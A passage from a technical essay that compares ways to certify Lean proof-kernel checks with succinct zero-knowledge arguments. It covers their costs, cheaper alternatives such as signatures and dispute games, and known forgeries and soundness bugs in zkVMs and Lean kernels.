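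Luick and colleagues also ran an ordinary version of their checker in a general-purpose zero-knowledge system. For a six-step proof, this took 1 hour 51 minutes, while ZKSMT took 2 seconds. The 3,330-fold gap is strong evidence that a specialized design is faster than the system they tested, but it probably overstates the gap with current zkVMs. SP1, for example, took 12 seconds to run all of nanoda on a small Lean theorem and produce a STARK.

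### Inferences as matrix algebra

Prunescu's polynomial fingerprints also turn logic into arithmetic, but without any cryptography. He starts from matrices of the form

```
M(x) = | x  1 |
       | 0  1 |
```

Each basic proposition gets one such matrix. The arrow in "A → B" gets three, one for the arrow itself and one for each side, so that "A → B" and "B → A" have different fingerprints. Writing [A] for the fingerprint of A, the rule is

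```
[A → B] = M(i) + M(j)[A] + M(k)[B]
```

Modus ponens runs this equation backwards:

```
[B] = M(k)⁻¹ ( [A → B] − M(i) − M(j)[A] )
```

Suppose that the random values are 5 for A, 7 for B, and i = 2, j = 3, k = 4. Then

```
[A] = | 5  1 |     [B] = | 7  1 |     [A → B] = | 45  10 |
      | 0  1 |           | 0  1 |               |  0   3 |
```

Subtracting M(2) and M(3)[A] from the last matrix leaves 28 and 5 in the top row, with 0 and 1 below. Multiplying by the inverse of M(4) turns the top row into 7 and 1, which gives [B]. A checker can do this without looking at the formulas, however long they are. Substituting a formula for a variable also takes one matrix calculation, even if the variable occurs 15 times. Methods that treat formulas as strings of symbols need a separate proof line for each occurrence.

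Comparing only the last fingerprint with that of the claimed conclusion, as Prunescu's procedure does, isn't enough, because errors in different lines can cancel out. The following "proof" claims that A implies B for any A and B. The numbers are the top left entries of the matrices, with the same random values as before:

```
1.  A → A                                              37
2.  (A → A) → (A → A)                                 261
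3.  (A → B) → (A → B)                                 317
4.  ((A → B) → (A → A)) → ((A → B) → (A → B))        2125
5.  modus ponens on 1 and 3  (invalid)                 51
6.  modus ponens on 2 and 4  (invalid)                335
7.  modus ponens on 5 and 6  (invalid)                 45
```

Lines 1 to 4 are true. Line 5 is invalid because line 1 isn't the left side of line 3, and line 6 fails in the same way. Yet line 7 has the fingerprint of "A → B", and the rest of the matrix matches too. Other random values wouldn't expose the errors, because the cancellation is exact whenever the false formula and the true one used in its place have the same number of symbols, as "A → B" and "A → A" do.

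To repair the method, the verifier can compute a second fingerprint for each line directly from its written formula and compare the two at every step. It then has to read every formula, which loses some of the method's speed. With or without this repair, the verifier visits every line of the proof. As Prunescu suggests, the method may be most useful inside a succinct argument, because simple matrix arithmetic translates easily into equations.

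### The designs compared

| Design | Logic covered | Verifier's work | Prover's work | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPi | Lean without quotient types or η-reduction | Check one very short certificate | Up to 4.5 minutes per theorem in the reported tests | Research prototype |
| macroLean | All of Lean | About 0.3 s for a 4 KB certificate | 15 to 19 minutes for tiny theorems, or 12 to 120 s without PlonK | Course project |
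| µLean | A small logic of its own | 0.6 to 0.9 s for about 3 MB | 3 to 67 s for tiny theorems | Course project; fails on √2 |
| Ix | Lean | Goal: under 0.1 s for about 1 KB | Prove parts on several GPUs, then aggregate | Pre-alpha |
| Block model | Logics with simple inference rules | Check one short certificate | 1.2 to 4.3 times as long as ZKUNSAT | Company implementation |
| ZKUNSAT | Boolean logic | Take part throughout; data grows with the proof | Up to 3.1 hours in the reported tests | Research prototype |
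| ZKSMT | Boolean logic, equality, linear integer arithmetic | Take part throughout | About 3 hours for 200,000 steps | Research prototype |
| Polynomial fingerprints | Propositional, first-order and some other logics | Visit every line | Write out the formal proof | Theory; needs the repair above |

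## When is a wrapped check cheaper than running the kernel?

Making a certificate costs far more than running the kernel once, so it saves work only if many people would otherwise check the same proof. Let T be the cost of running the kernel, P the cost of producing the certificate, v the cost of verifying it, and N the number of verifiers. If everyone runs the kernel, they spend NT between them. If one prover makes a certificate and the others verify it, the total is P + Nv. The certificate is therefore cheaper when

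```
N(T − v) > P
```

If v is at least as large as T, the left side can't be positive, and no number of verifiers is enough. If v is tiny compared with T, the condition is close to N > P/T. P/T is the prover overhead, so a system whose prover does 10,000 times as much work as the original computation needs slightly more than 10,000 verifiers to reduce the total work.

### Small theorems never break even

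In tests by Wang and colleagues, Lean checked the proof of n + m = m + n in 2.6 ms, but a certificate for it took 135 to 276 ms to verify. Using the certificate therefore takes each verifier at least 132 ms longer than running Lean, even before counting the time needed to make it.

Verification time hardly depends on proof size, so T exceeds v once a proof is large enough. With the official kernel, this happens at a few megabytes. Breitner's Kernel Arena includes a 3.6 MB file with the opening part of Lean's core library, which the official kernel checks in 380 ms. A certificate that takes 276 ms to verify would save each verifier about a tenth of a second. But nano-lean, the fastest kernel in the Arena, checks the same file in about 25 ms, so its users would still lose time by verifying the certificate instead.

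### Lean's core library

Init, the part of Lean's core library that nearly every Lean file loads, is a better test. Its export is 332 MB. The official kernel checks it in 66.9 seconds and nano-lean in about 3.9.

The estimate of P comes from *feat: Add SP1 and Zisk kernel proving backends*, a draft change to the project's code from May and June by an Ix developer, samuelburnham (2026). The draft runs Ix's Rust kernel in Zisk, a zkVM, instead of using Ix's own language for writing equations. Whole-library proving worked from start to finish on small examples. For Init, the developer calls it possible "in principle". The work would split into 288 parts and take 37 to 45 hours on one GPU, in a machine with 256 GB of memory. The estimate counts about 52,000 declarations, close to the 54,475 in Lean Kernel Arena's copy of Init, so it is fair to compare the computing requirements for the two.

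The table sets v to 0.1 seconds, Ix's target, and treats an hour of GPU time as equal to an hour on one processor core.

| What each verifier would otherwise do | T | Verifiers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the official kernel | 66.9 s | 2,000 to 2,400 |
| Run nano-lean | 3.9 s | 35,000 to 42,000 |
| Download the file at 100 megabits per second, then run nano-lean | 30.5 s | 4,400 to 5,300 |

GPU time usually costs more than CPU time, so the true numbers are higher. If a GPU hour costs as much as 20 core-hours, the first row becomes 40,000 to 48,000. The third row measures waiting rather than computing, so it matters mainly to someone with a slow connection.

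The second row slightly understates the case for certificates because it compares a slow kernel inside the zkVM with a very fast one outside. According to the same draft, a part with c billion processor steps needs about 45 + 32c GB of memory, and the planner fills at most 78% of the machine's memory. That allows 4.8 billion steps per part, or up to 1.4 trillion for all 288. The official kernel executes about 400 billion instructions on Init, and nano-lean only 24 billion. If nano-lean ran in Zisk at the same speed, with one step per instruction, a certificate would take around 40 minutes and break even at 600 to 700 verifiers. This estimate is optimistic, since the parts may not all be full and one instruction on an ordinary processor may become several in Zisk. But it suggests that choosing a faster kernel is the first step toward producing certificates with less computation.

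Larger libraries don't obviously change the ratio. If proving time grows in proportion to the official kernel's time, Mathlib would take 47 to 57 days on one GPU, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 2 to 7 years. Spreading the work over many GPUs shortens the wait but leaves the total GPU time about the same.

Ix has been improving. In June, a theorem about vectors exhausted the memory of a 128 GB machine (samuelburnham, 2026, *ci: Add Aiur compile + typecheck benchmark workflow*). By November, that theorem was the README's worked example for proving on a GPU.

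A prover can also reuse old certificates. When samuelburnham proved a theorem about multiplication after one about addition, stored certificates covered 34 of the 47 pieces of work, or 72%. Reuse helps with a library that changes every day, because only the new material needs new certificates. It changes the break-even number less than one might expect, since people who run the kernel can skip unchanged material too.

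### What proving costs now

Coinlive's *Understanding the Jolt zkEVM launched by a16z*, a repost of the launch text for the zkVM Jolt, puts the overhead of earlier zkVMs at a factor of about 100 million. By mid-2025, it was much lower. Starknet, a blockchain project, timed several systems on CPUs alone as they certified 2.1 million steps of the Fibonacci sequence. Its own prover took 31 seconds, Jolt 108, SP1 128 and RISC Zero 606. An ordinary program does these additions in a few milliseconds, so the overhead was a factor of very roughly 10,000 to 200,000.

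The same benchmark helps explain the poor results for tiny theorems. SP1 took 15 seconds for 32,768 steps, and only 8.5 times as long for 64 times as many steps. Much of the time on a short run is therefore fixed overhead.

The best evidence of the recent trend comes from Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers all rerun every block of transactions to check it. Developers want one prover to certify each block so that the other computers can skip this work. Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*, reported in July that a preview of OpenVM 2.1 could keep up with the chain on four GPUs, half as many as the version released three weeks earlier. In October, the company ZKsync reported doing it with one GPU, which proved 7,200 consecutive blocks, 99% of them in under 10 seconds, according to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).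 If the GPUs are comparable, the number needed fell from eight to one in little more than three months.

An eightfold reduction would cut the certificate for Init to about five hours and lower the break-even point against the official kernel to 250–300 verifiers. I would not count on proof kernels benefiting that much, though.

Developers tune zkVMs for Ethereum's workload, which is largely a few standard cryptographic operations, by giving those operations their own efficient equations. Such shortcuts help much less with a kernel's work, which is comparing expressions and following pointers.

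General code is still slow to prove. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes running a small C compiler in RISC Zero on 200 random programs, none larger than 83 KB. The median program took 79 seconds to compile with a certificate, and the slowest took 16 minutes. *Running Core's real consensus code inside a zkVM* describes a test in August with the ordinary Bitcoin software. The test split one block into 16 chunks, and the first ten took 6.5 hours on one GPU, whereas Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes.

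Kernels are also getting faster. In February, nanoda was the fastest complete kernel in the Arena. By late November, nano-lean checked Mathlib 15 times faster than nanoda. Whenever verifiers switch to a faster kernel and the prover doesn't, the break-even number rises.

Ethereum also has a stronger reason to use certificates than mathematics does. Thousands of computers have to check each block within seconds, and a slow one falls behind. No mathematical proof has a deadline like this, and few have thousands of people who need to run a kernel on them. Slides from *EPF Study Group #3* (2026) give the time to verify a certificate as constant and below 100 ms, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Benchmarking zkVMs* puts it at a couple of milliseconds. Certificates have not yet replaced re-running the blocks, however. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026)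 describes a trial on one of Ethereum's test networks in which 16 GPUs produced more than 36,000 certificates, each in six or seven seconds, while the validators continued to run the blocks themselves.

### Verifiers that cannot run the kernel

The break-even condition assumes that every verifier can run the kernel. If a verifier can't, a certificate may be worth producing even when N is 1.

A wrapped check is most clearly cheaper on a blockchain. Ethereum charges for each step of a program in units called gas, and every computer on the network repeats the step. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a Lean kernel written for this environment in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. It gives no wrong answers on the Arena's tests, but it declines 11 of the 97 invalid proofs and 44 of the 150 valid ones. Those 44 include every large library, among them Init, Mathlib and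 the Navier–Stokes proof, and even the 3.6 MB opening of the core library. Tiny proofs take about a second on an ordinary computer that simulates the chain, and one 50 KB file takes 600 times as long as with the official kernel. The program is 61.6 KB, which exceeds Ethereum's current limit on code size, although a planned upgrade would make room for it.

Verifying a Groth16 certificate on Ethereum uses roughly 200,000 gas, about a three-hundredth of the 60 million allowed per block, however long the original proof was. A contract could hold a prize and pay it to whoever proves a given theorem. *Ix* suggests another use, in which a blockchain accepts a software update only with a certificate that the new version meets its specification. For both uses, 40 hours of GPU time might be reasonable.

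The case for a wrapped check is weaker on small devices. The kernel kefir has a WebAssembly version that can run in a web browser. It checks Init in about 19 seconds, the Navier–Stokes proof in under two minutes and all of Mathlib in 7.6 minutes, using 2.7 GB of memory. Many phones have that much memory, so the 5.9 GB download is probably a bigger obstacle for them than the check. A smart card or a sensor can't run a kernel on Mathlib, but it rarely needs to, because it usually already accepts its manufacturer's signature for software updates.

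Certificates could spare AI agents from rechecking every lemma they receive, but they would save time only when many agents share a certificate, because the kernel checks lemmas quickly. The official kernel averages 1.2 ms per declaration on Init. At that rate, 1,000 agents that each receive the same 10,000 lemmas would need 3.4 core-hours in total to check them. Verifying a separate certificate for every lemma, at 135 ms each, would take 375 hours. One certificate for the whole batch would take almost no time to verify, but producing it at the speed in the Ix estimate would take 7.9 GPU-hours, more than twice as long as all the kernel runs combined. With more than about 2,300 agents, the batch certificate would take less time than the kernel runs, unless the agents used a faster kernel.

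### Cheaper ways to rely on someone else's check

A verifier who can't or won't run the kernel has options besides a succinct argument. These also depend on a sound kernel and a correct formal statement, but they differ in what else the verifier has to trust.

| Method | Cost of producing the evidence | What the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | One kernel run | The signer's honesty, and the security of the signer's machine and key |
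| Several re-runs, all of which must agree | One run per kernel | At least one honest party running a kernel without the relevant bug |
| Attested hardware | One run on a special chip | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to whoever owns it |
| Cache | Nothing for unchanged material | The earlier check, the storage and the hash function |
| Dispute game | One run by the claimant and one by a challenger | Somebody honest who has the file, checks it and objects in time |
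| Succinct argument | 37 to 45 GPU-hours for Init | The cryptographic assumptions and the software built on them |

The simplest wrapped check is a signature. Someone runs the kernel and signs a statement that it accepted a file with a certain hash. Checking the signature takes well under a millisecond, and P is barely more than T, so two verifiers are enough to make it worthwhile. People already rely on unsigned versions of this. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* runs Comparator on every submission, and most readers presumably trust the result without checking it themselves. A dishonest signer can easily sign a false statement, but if the proof file is public, anyone can run the kernel and expose the lie. This safeguard is lost if the file is secret or no longer exists.

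When several parties re-run the check, no one has to rely on just one of them. Running the official kernel, nanoda and the Arena's three fastest accurate kernels on Init takes about two minutes, less than a thousandth of the time the certificate takes. Using several kernels also protects against a bug in any one of them, which a certificate for that kernel can't do. A prover could match this only by making a separate certificate for each kernel.

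If each of three parties had an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting a bad proof, all three would accept it one time in a million, but real kernels aren't that independent. Lean4Lean derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, as Lean Kernel Arena acknowledges, and in September the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. Several re-runs still seem the best choice for a public proof of ordinary size, and they don't require powerful hardware. In February, Breitner ran all five of the Arena's checkers on all its tests in six hours on a weak virtual machine.

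Attested hardware replaces the signer with a chip. The chip runs the kernel in a protected area and signs a report of which program it ran, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This takes little more computation than an ordinary run, and the operator can't just type in a false result. But an operator who owns the machine can attack it physically, so a report from a chip in a neutral data centre is better evidence than one from the prover's own office.

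A cache stores the results of earlier checks under the hash of what was checked. A verifier's own cache adds very little that has to be trusted, and it saves most of the work when a library changes slightly. Somebody else's cache gives no more assurance than a signed statement from that person that the checks passed.

### Settling a disagreement at a single step

In a dispute game, a claimant states that the kernel accepted a file, and the claim stands unless somebody challenges it before a deadline. If somebody does, both sides run the kernel and record a hash of the computer's memory after every instruction. A referee compares their hashes at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement begins in the second half, and otherwise it begins in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until the two sides agree on the memory before one instruction and disagree after it, and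 then executes that instruction.

For the official kernel's run on Init, 39 halvings are enough. Mathlib takes 30 times as many instructions but only five more halvings. The referee therefore needs so little computing power that a blockchain program can serve as one.

*Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021) describes SPRIG, a protocol that applies a similar idea to the structure of a mathematical proof. The claimant first publishes only the main steps. A challenger picks a doubtful step, and the claimant has to break it into smaller ones. If the dispute continues, it eventually reaches a step with a formal proof short enough for a machine to check. Both sides put up money, so publishing a faulty proof or asking for trivial details can be expensive.

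Unlike the methods in the table, SPRIG doesn't require anyone to write out the whole formal proof. If each step splits into ten and the proof is six levels deep, it has a million steps at the bottom, but a dispute exposes only about 60 statements on the way down. If an AI system has already formalized the whole proof, SPRIG's only remaining advantage is that the referee does little work.

The weakness of any dispute game is that it accepts a claim nobody challenges, so a false claim passes if everyone assumes that somebody else is checking. Rewards for successful challenges help, but challengers have little to gain from checking when claimants almost never cheat. The verifier also has to wait for the deadline, and a challenger needs the proof file.

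Dispute games and succinct arguments can work together. Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, lets a participant challenge a claim by submitting a succinct argument, so the slow proving step happens only when people disagree. If one claim in 1,000 about a library like Init led to a dispute, the average proving time would fall from around 40 hours to between two and three minutes per claim. Even if the claimant and one watcher each ran the kernel as well, this arrangement would cost less than having every verifier run the official kernel once there were five verifiers, assuming equal prices for GPU and processor time.

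## What new errors can a succinct argument let in?

Designers of succinct arguments usually aim for a soundness error of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. That figure limits the chance that a false claim passes the random tests by luck, assuming everything else works. If the software around the tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a bug that a forger can use, the verifier's risk is about 1 in 1,000, and lowering the soundness error to 2⁻¹²⁸ does not noticeably reduce it.

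### What the verifier has to trust

Someone who accepts a certificate for a kernel's run still has to trust the kernel and its logic. The certificate adds four things to the trusted base:

| Addition | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Guest program (the program inside the zkVM) | The kernel as compiled for the virtual machine, including any changes that make it fit or run faster |
| Constraints | The equations must rule out every incorrect run of the guest program |
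| Cryptography | The hash function, the Fiat–Shamir method and the theory behind the random tests |
| Verifier | The program that checks the certificate, and its comparison of the kernel's and the statement's hashes |

The constraints alone have many parts. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) describes a typical design, in which the zkVM splits a run of up to a billion instructions into segments and groups similar instructions into "chips", each with its own equations. Another argument shows that every read from memory returns what the program last wrote there. The prover then merges the segments' certificates in a tree until one remains. An error in any of these parts, or in how they connect, could let an incorrect run through.

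### The checking program: Google's quantum circuit

In April 2026, the security company Trail of Bits forged a certificate that Google's verification code accepted. Two weeks earlier, Google's Quantum AI group had used SP1, the zkVM that macroLean also uses, to certify that it had an unusually efficient quantum circuit, which it kept secret. The circuit adds two points on an elliptic curve, an essential step in a quantum attack on a common type of cryptographic key. Google concluded that first-generation quantum computers could break such keys in as little as nine minutes.

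The guest program read the secret circuit, simulated it on 9,024 random inputs, and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong. It also counted the circuit's operations, qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and is much harder to build than most gates. If the counts were within certain limits, the program published those limits.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the certified figures:

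| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Adding points on an elliptic curve involves multiplication, which a quantum circuit can't do with simpler gates alone, so a count of zero Toffoli gates is impossible. The forged circuit gave the right answer on all 9,024 inputs, and only its gate count was false. By Trail of Bits' own count, it used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits.

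The simulator had two important bugs. It didn't check that the circuit file was well formed, so a malformed instruction could make it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also didn't check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits, so the circuit could erase information. Quantum gates are reversible, so no real circuit could save qubits and operations this way.

Trail of Bits presumes that Google had turned off some safety checks to make the certificate faster to produce. A zkVM has to prove every instruction, including those that only check for errors. With a prover overhead of 10,000 times, checks that take one second in an ordinary run add nearly three hours of proving. Programmers therefore have a much stronger reason than usual to leave them out.

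SP1 worked as intended, and Trail of Bits didn't break any cryptography. The forged certificate correctly shows that Google's program reported these figures for some secret input. It has the same verifying key as Google's certificates, and nobody can tell it apart from one for a real improvement. Google has since fixed the program, and the forgery doesn't affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the simulator with good instructions.

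A wrapped Lean kernel has a similar weak point. macroLean's guest program reads a binary file that the prover prepares outside the virtual machine, so it has to treat the file as potentially malicious. nanoda's perfect score in the Kernel Arena doesn't cover how the program handles this file, because the Arena tests nanoda on Lean's ordinary export format. Anyone relying on the wrapped version should test it with the 97 invalid proofs and with deliberately malformed binary files.

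Libraries for guest programs can have the same problem. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a critical bug that their AI auditor found in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library checks equations between pairings, a type of function that many cryptographic schemes use. To save work, it used a hint from the prover but didn't check the hint fully, so a dishonest prover could make any such equation appear to hold. OpenVM's proving system was not at fault, and version 1.6.0 fixes the library. A proof kernel doesn't need pairings, but its developers might well use hints to save work, and each hint needs a complete check.

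### Missing constraints

The doubling example shows what happens when a designer leaves out a constraint. The verifier there tested all three doublings in a transcript that should read 1, 2, 4, 8. Suppose the designer forgets the middle one. The verifier then checks only that some polynomial q(x) of degree at most 1 satisfies

```
A(x+1) − 2A(x) = q(x) · x(x−2)
```

For the false transcript 1, 2, 5, 10, the left side is x(2−x). The forger sends q = −1, and the two sides agree at all 101 values of x. A larger field or more tests wouldn't expose the forgery. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) says that a missing check lets a protocol prove a weaker statement than intended "with probability one".

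Kim's paper bounds the chance that GKR, the interactive proof system of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, accepts a false claim about a circuit's output. For a circuit with 20 layers of about a million wires each, over the field that Kim uses, the bound is about 2⁻¹¹². It applies to the circuit as written, so it offers no protection if the circuit omits a rule.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding omissions. The correct transcript 1, 2, 4, 8 still passes the weakened test, so a developer who only tries honest runs won't notice the problem. Kim gives a realistic example, a circuit that checks a path through a Merkle tree and needs a constraint to chain the hashes together. Data from an honest program always satisfies this constraint, so a theorem that considers only such data would still be true without it.

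In 2025, LambdaClass, 3MI Labs and Aligned disclosed two omissions in version 3.4.0 of SP1's development kit. One left a program's public output unconstrained if the program stopped early. The other was that the first stage of merging certificates did not check whether the program had finished. Together, these omissions let a prover attach any output to any program. The researchers produced a certificate that 42 is prime, and another that seemed to show they knew the secret key to the address in Bitcoin's first block.

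They did this without changing the guest programs, so comparing a program's hash with the expected one would not have exposed the forgery. If the guest program had been nanoda, the same method should have produced an "accept" for a false theorem.

The later merging stages included the missing check, so a forger couldn't have shrunk the forged certificate further. But the standard verification software also accepted certificates straight from the first stage. LambdaClass blames complicated code and commercial pressure to release it too early.

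### Predictable randomness

The usual security proof for the Fiat–Shamir method treats the hash function as a random oracle. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a widely studied succinct argument based on GKR can fail when a real hash function replaces the oracle. Earlier failures of this kind involved protocols that cryptographers had designed to fail.

The attack works because a hash function is a program, so a prover can build a circuit that computes it, anticipate the "random" choices, and arrange a false result that passes the tests. Such a circuit exists for any hash function the designers pick. The prover can also rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but has an accepting certificate for whatever output the prover wants.

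The attacker needs to choose the circuit. Accepting certificates only for one known kernel removes most of that freedom, which is a good reason to insist on a fixed program. Some freedom may remain, because Lean's kernel will carry out almost any calculation that a proof term contains, and a prover could write a proof term that computes the hash.

### How many places does the verifier have to read?

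Many security estimates for SNARKs also relied on a conjecture that turned out to be false. It concerns Reed–Solomon codes, which consist of the tables of values that low-degree polynomials can produce. A verifier can test many tables at once by adding them together with random weights and testing the sum. This is safe if there is a proximity gap, meaning that if any of the tables is far from every low-degree polynomial, the sum almost certainly is too.

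If a fraction δ of the sum's entries would have to change to make it a proper table, a test at one random position catches the problem with probability about δ. The verifier has to read fewer positions when the proximity gap holds for a larger δ.

Let ρ be the number of coefficients in the polynomial divided by the length of the table. Mathematicians have proved that proximity gaps hold up to the Johnson bound, δ = 1 − √ρ. Many designers assumed that they hold up to nearly 1 − ρ, the code's capacity. For ρ = 1/2 and 100 positions, ignoring smaller sources of error, the soundness error would be

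```
using the proved bound:     (0.707)^100 = 2^-50
using the conjecture:       (0.5)^100   = 2^-100
```

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of the conjecture, including ones behind FRI and WHIR, two widely used tests of this type. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simpler counterexample for tables whose points form a multiplicative subgroup. Such points give the short formula xⁿ − 1, which makes practical schemes fast. By contrast, *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) showed that codes with randomly chosen points have proximity gaps up to capacity.

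The conjecture has been proved false only in a narrow strip below capacity. Kambiré (2026), in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, gives a detailed proof that the failure begins within a distance of order 1/log n below capacity, where n is the length of the table. For 16 million entries, 1/log₂ n is about 4 percentage points. If the strip were exactly that wide and the conjecture held everywhere below it, checking the 100 positions would give an error of about 2⁻⁸⁸. This estimate is rough because the theorem doesn't fix the constant that sets the strip's width.

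Nobody knows what happens between that strip and the Johnson bound. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, settling this is as hard as an open problem about list decoding, which asks how many polynomials can lie close to one damaged table. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the remaining problems, and the Ethereum Foundation has announced a prize for them.

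Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline* reports that the disproofs lowered the effective security of the Ethereum zkVMs that depended on the conjecture. The Ethereum Foundation responded with stricter targets. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, zkVMs should reach an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as an interim step and a provable 2⁻¹²⁸ by the end of 2026, with certificates no larger than 300 KB.

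Designers can repair this problem by having the verifier read more positions, which makes the certificate longer. In the example above, reading 200 positions instead of 100 restores the 2⁻¹⁰⁰ error using only the proved bound. Better theorems may allow shorter certificates. The usual bounds include an error of n/q, where q is the size of the field, and the factor n reduces security by 24 bits for a table of 16 million entries. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) removes this factor by choosing the random weights differently. In August, the Ethereum Foundation's *better codes challenge* (2026) invited people to use AI agents to improve one such bound, with Lean checking every improvement.

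### Kernels have bugs too

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`.

The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to a missing type check for certain nested data types. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

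A week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's file, because of an unrelated bug. The official kernel never inspected one expression in the file, and that expression was deliberately chosen to be one the old nanoda wrongly allowed. The current version of nanoda had already fixed the bug. The Lean 4.32.2 release notes (Lean, 2026) therefore recommend that anyone who might receive malicious proofs keep nanoda up to date as well.

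More fixes followed in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August. Lean (2026) lists five soundness bugs in all for that version, including the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of the five could affect people who used Comparator without a second kernel such as nanoda. Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, blocked the proofs of `False` that OpenAI's models had found.

The August release also dealt with arithmetic bugs in older versions of GMP, the library that the official kernel uses for large numbers. According to the notes for version 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026), the bugs affect GMP releases before 6.3.0, and Lean's portable Linux version still used 6.1.2. The bugs are a particularly good example of why a second kernel is useful, since a kernel that doesn't use GMP will catch these errors. Henrik Böving had already pointed out that nanoda uses a different arithmetic library, written entirely in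 Rust (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

Checkers with different code can still make the same mistake. In Breitner's Kernel Arena, six of the 36 checkers accept the same 32 KB invalid proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes another invalid proof, which supplies its own false rule for natural numbers. A checker will accept this proof if it compares the rule only with itself instead of working out the correct one, as nanoda did until its author fixed it.

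Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of strings. Lean 4.34.0 fixes the bug.

### A second kernel needs the proof

A proof file contains the steps of the argument, so anyone who has it can check it with a different kernel or a corrected version of the same one. When Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the Collatz disproof, users could run the new kernel on Kumar's file and see that it rejected the proof. Someone who has only a certificate can't recheck the proof this way, because the certificate doesn't contain the steps a second kernel would need.

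If Kumar had published a certificate of the faulty kernel's run and kept the file secret, the certificate would still be valid today, because the old kernel did accept the file. Verifiers could stop accepting certificates from that version of the kernel, but they would then also reject certificates for good proofs. To tell the good proofs from the bad, they would have to ask each prover for the file or a new certificate.

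Sometimes a verifier can tell whether an old certificate exploits a bug. In the SP1 case, the value the software failed to check was public, so LambdaClass suggested checking it in stored certificates. The Google forgery can't be detected this way because the malformed circuit was part of the secret input.

Replacing certificates after a kernel fix takes a long time. At the speed estimated for Ix's draft system, certifying Mathlib on one GPU would take seven or eight weeks, while rerunning the kernel itself takes about half an hour. Lean's developers released soundness fixes on 28 July, 10 August and 21 August, so a prover who started with the first corrected kernel would have had to start again twice before finishing.

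Publishing the proof file with the certificate solves most of this. Many people can then rely on the certificate while a few check the file with other kernels, and everyone can return to the file if somebody finds a bug. This is impossible when the proof is secret or was too large to keep, as with most of the SAT proofs. Certificates are also most useful in these cases, so the guest program and zkVM need to be much more reliable there.

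### What formal verification covers

One way to make the constraints more reliable is to prove them correct in a proof assistant. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* describes how SP1's makers and the company Nethermind did this for the core of a newer version of SP1. They proved in Lean that the constraints for 62 processor instructions have the effects that the official RISC-V specification requires. These instructions include all the ordinary arithmetic, the jumps and branches, and the memory reads and writes.

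The theorem starts from a copy of the constraints that a program extracted from SP1's source code, and nobody has proved the extraction correct. It also assumes that the mechanism connecting the chips works, that certain lookup tables have their intended meaning, and that the underlying proving system is sound. The team hadn't yet proved that memory is consistent, meaning that a read returns the last value written. This is a serious gap for a proof kernel, which constantly follows pointers through memory.

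Proving a theorem with this scope would not have exposed either of the 2025 flaws in SP1, because they concerned public outputs and the merging of certificates. It also would not have exposed the bugs in Google's simulator, because the theorem does not cover whether a guest program works as intended.

The theorem assumes that Lean's kernel is correct, although the system itself certifies Lean proofs. This apparent circularity isn't a problem in practice, because anyone can check the theorem's proof directly with several kernels.

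*ArkLib* is a Lean library of machine-checked results about the protocols themselves. It covers the sumcheck protocol, FRI, WHIR and the Fiat–Shamir method, though some of the proofs are still in progress. Many provers in use are written in Rust, so a separate proof has to connect the Rust code to the protocol. Tools exist for translating Rust into Lean, but each system still needs its own proof.

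The Fiat–Shamir step is hard to cover in a security proof. A proof that models the hash function as an oracle can't rule out the 2025 attack, which depends on the difference between an oracle and a real hash function. Kim's bounds don't apply to this step because they cover only the interactive protocol, in which the verifier picks its own random numbers.

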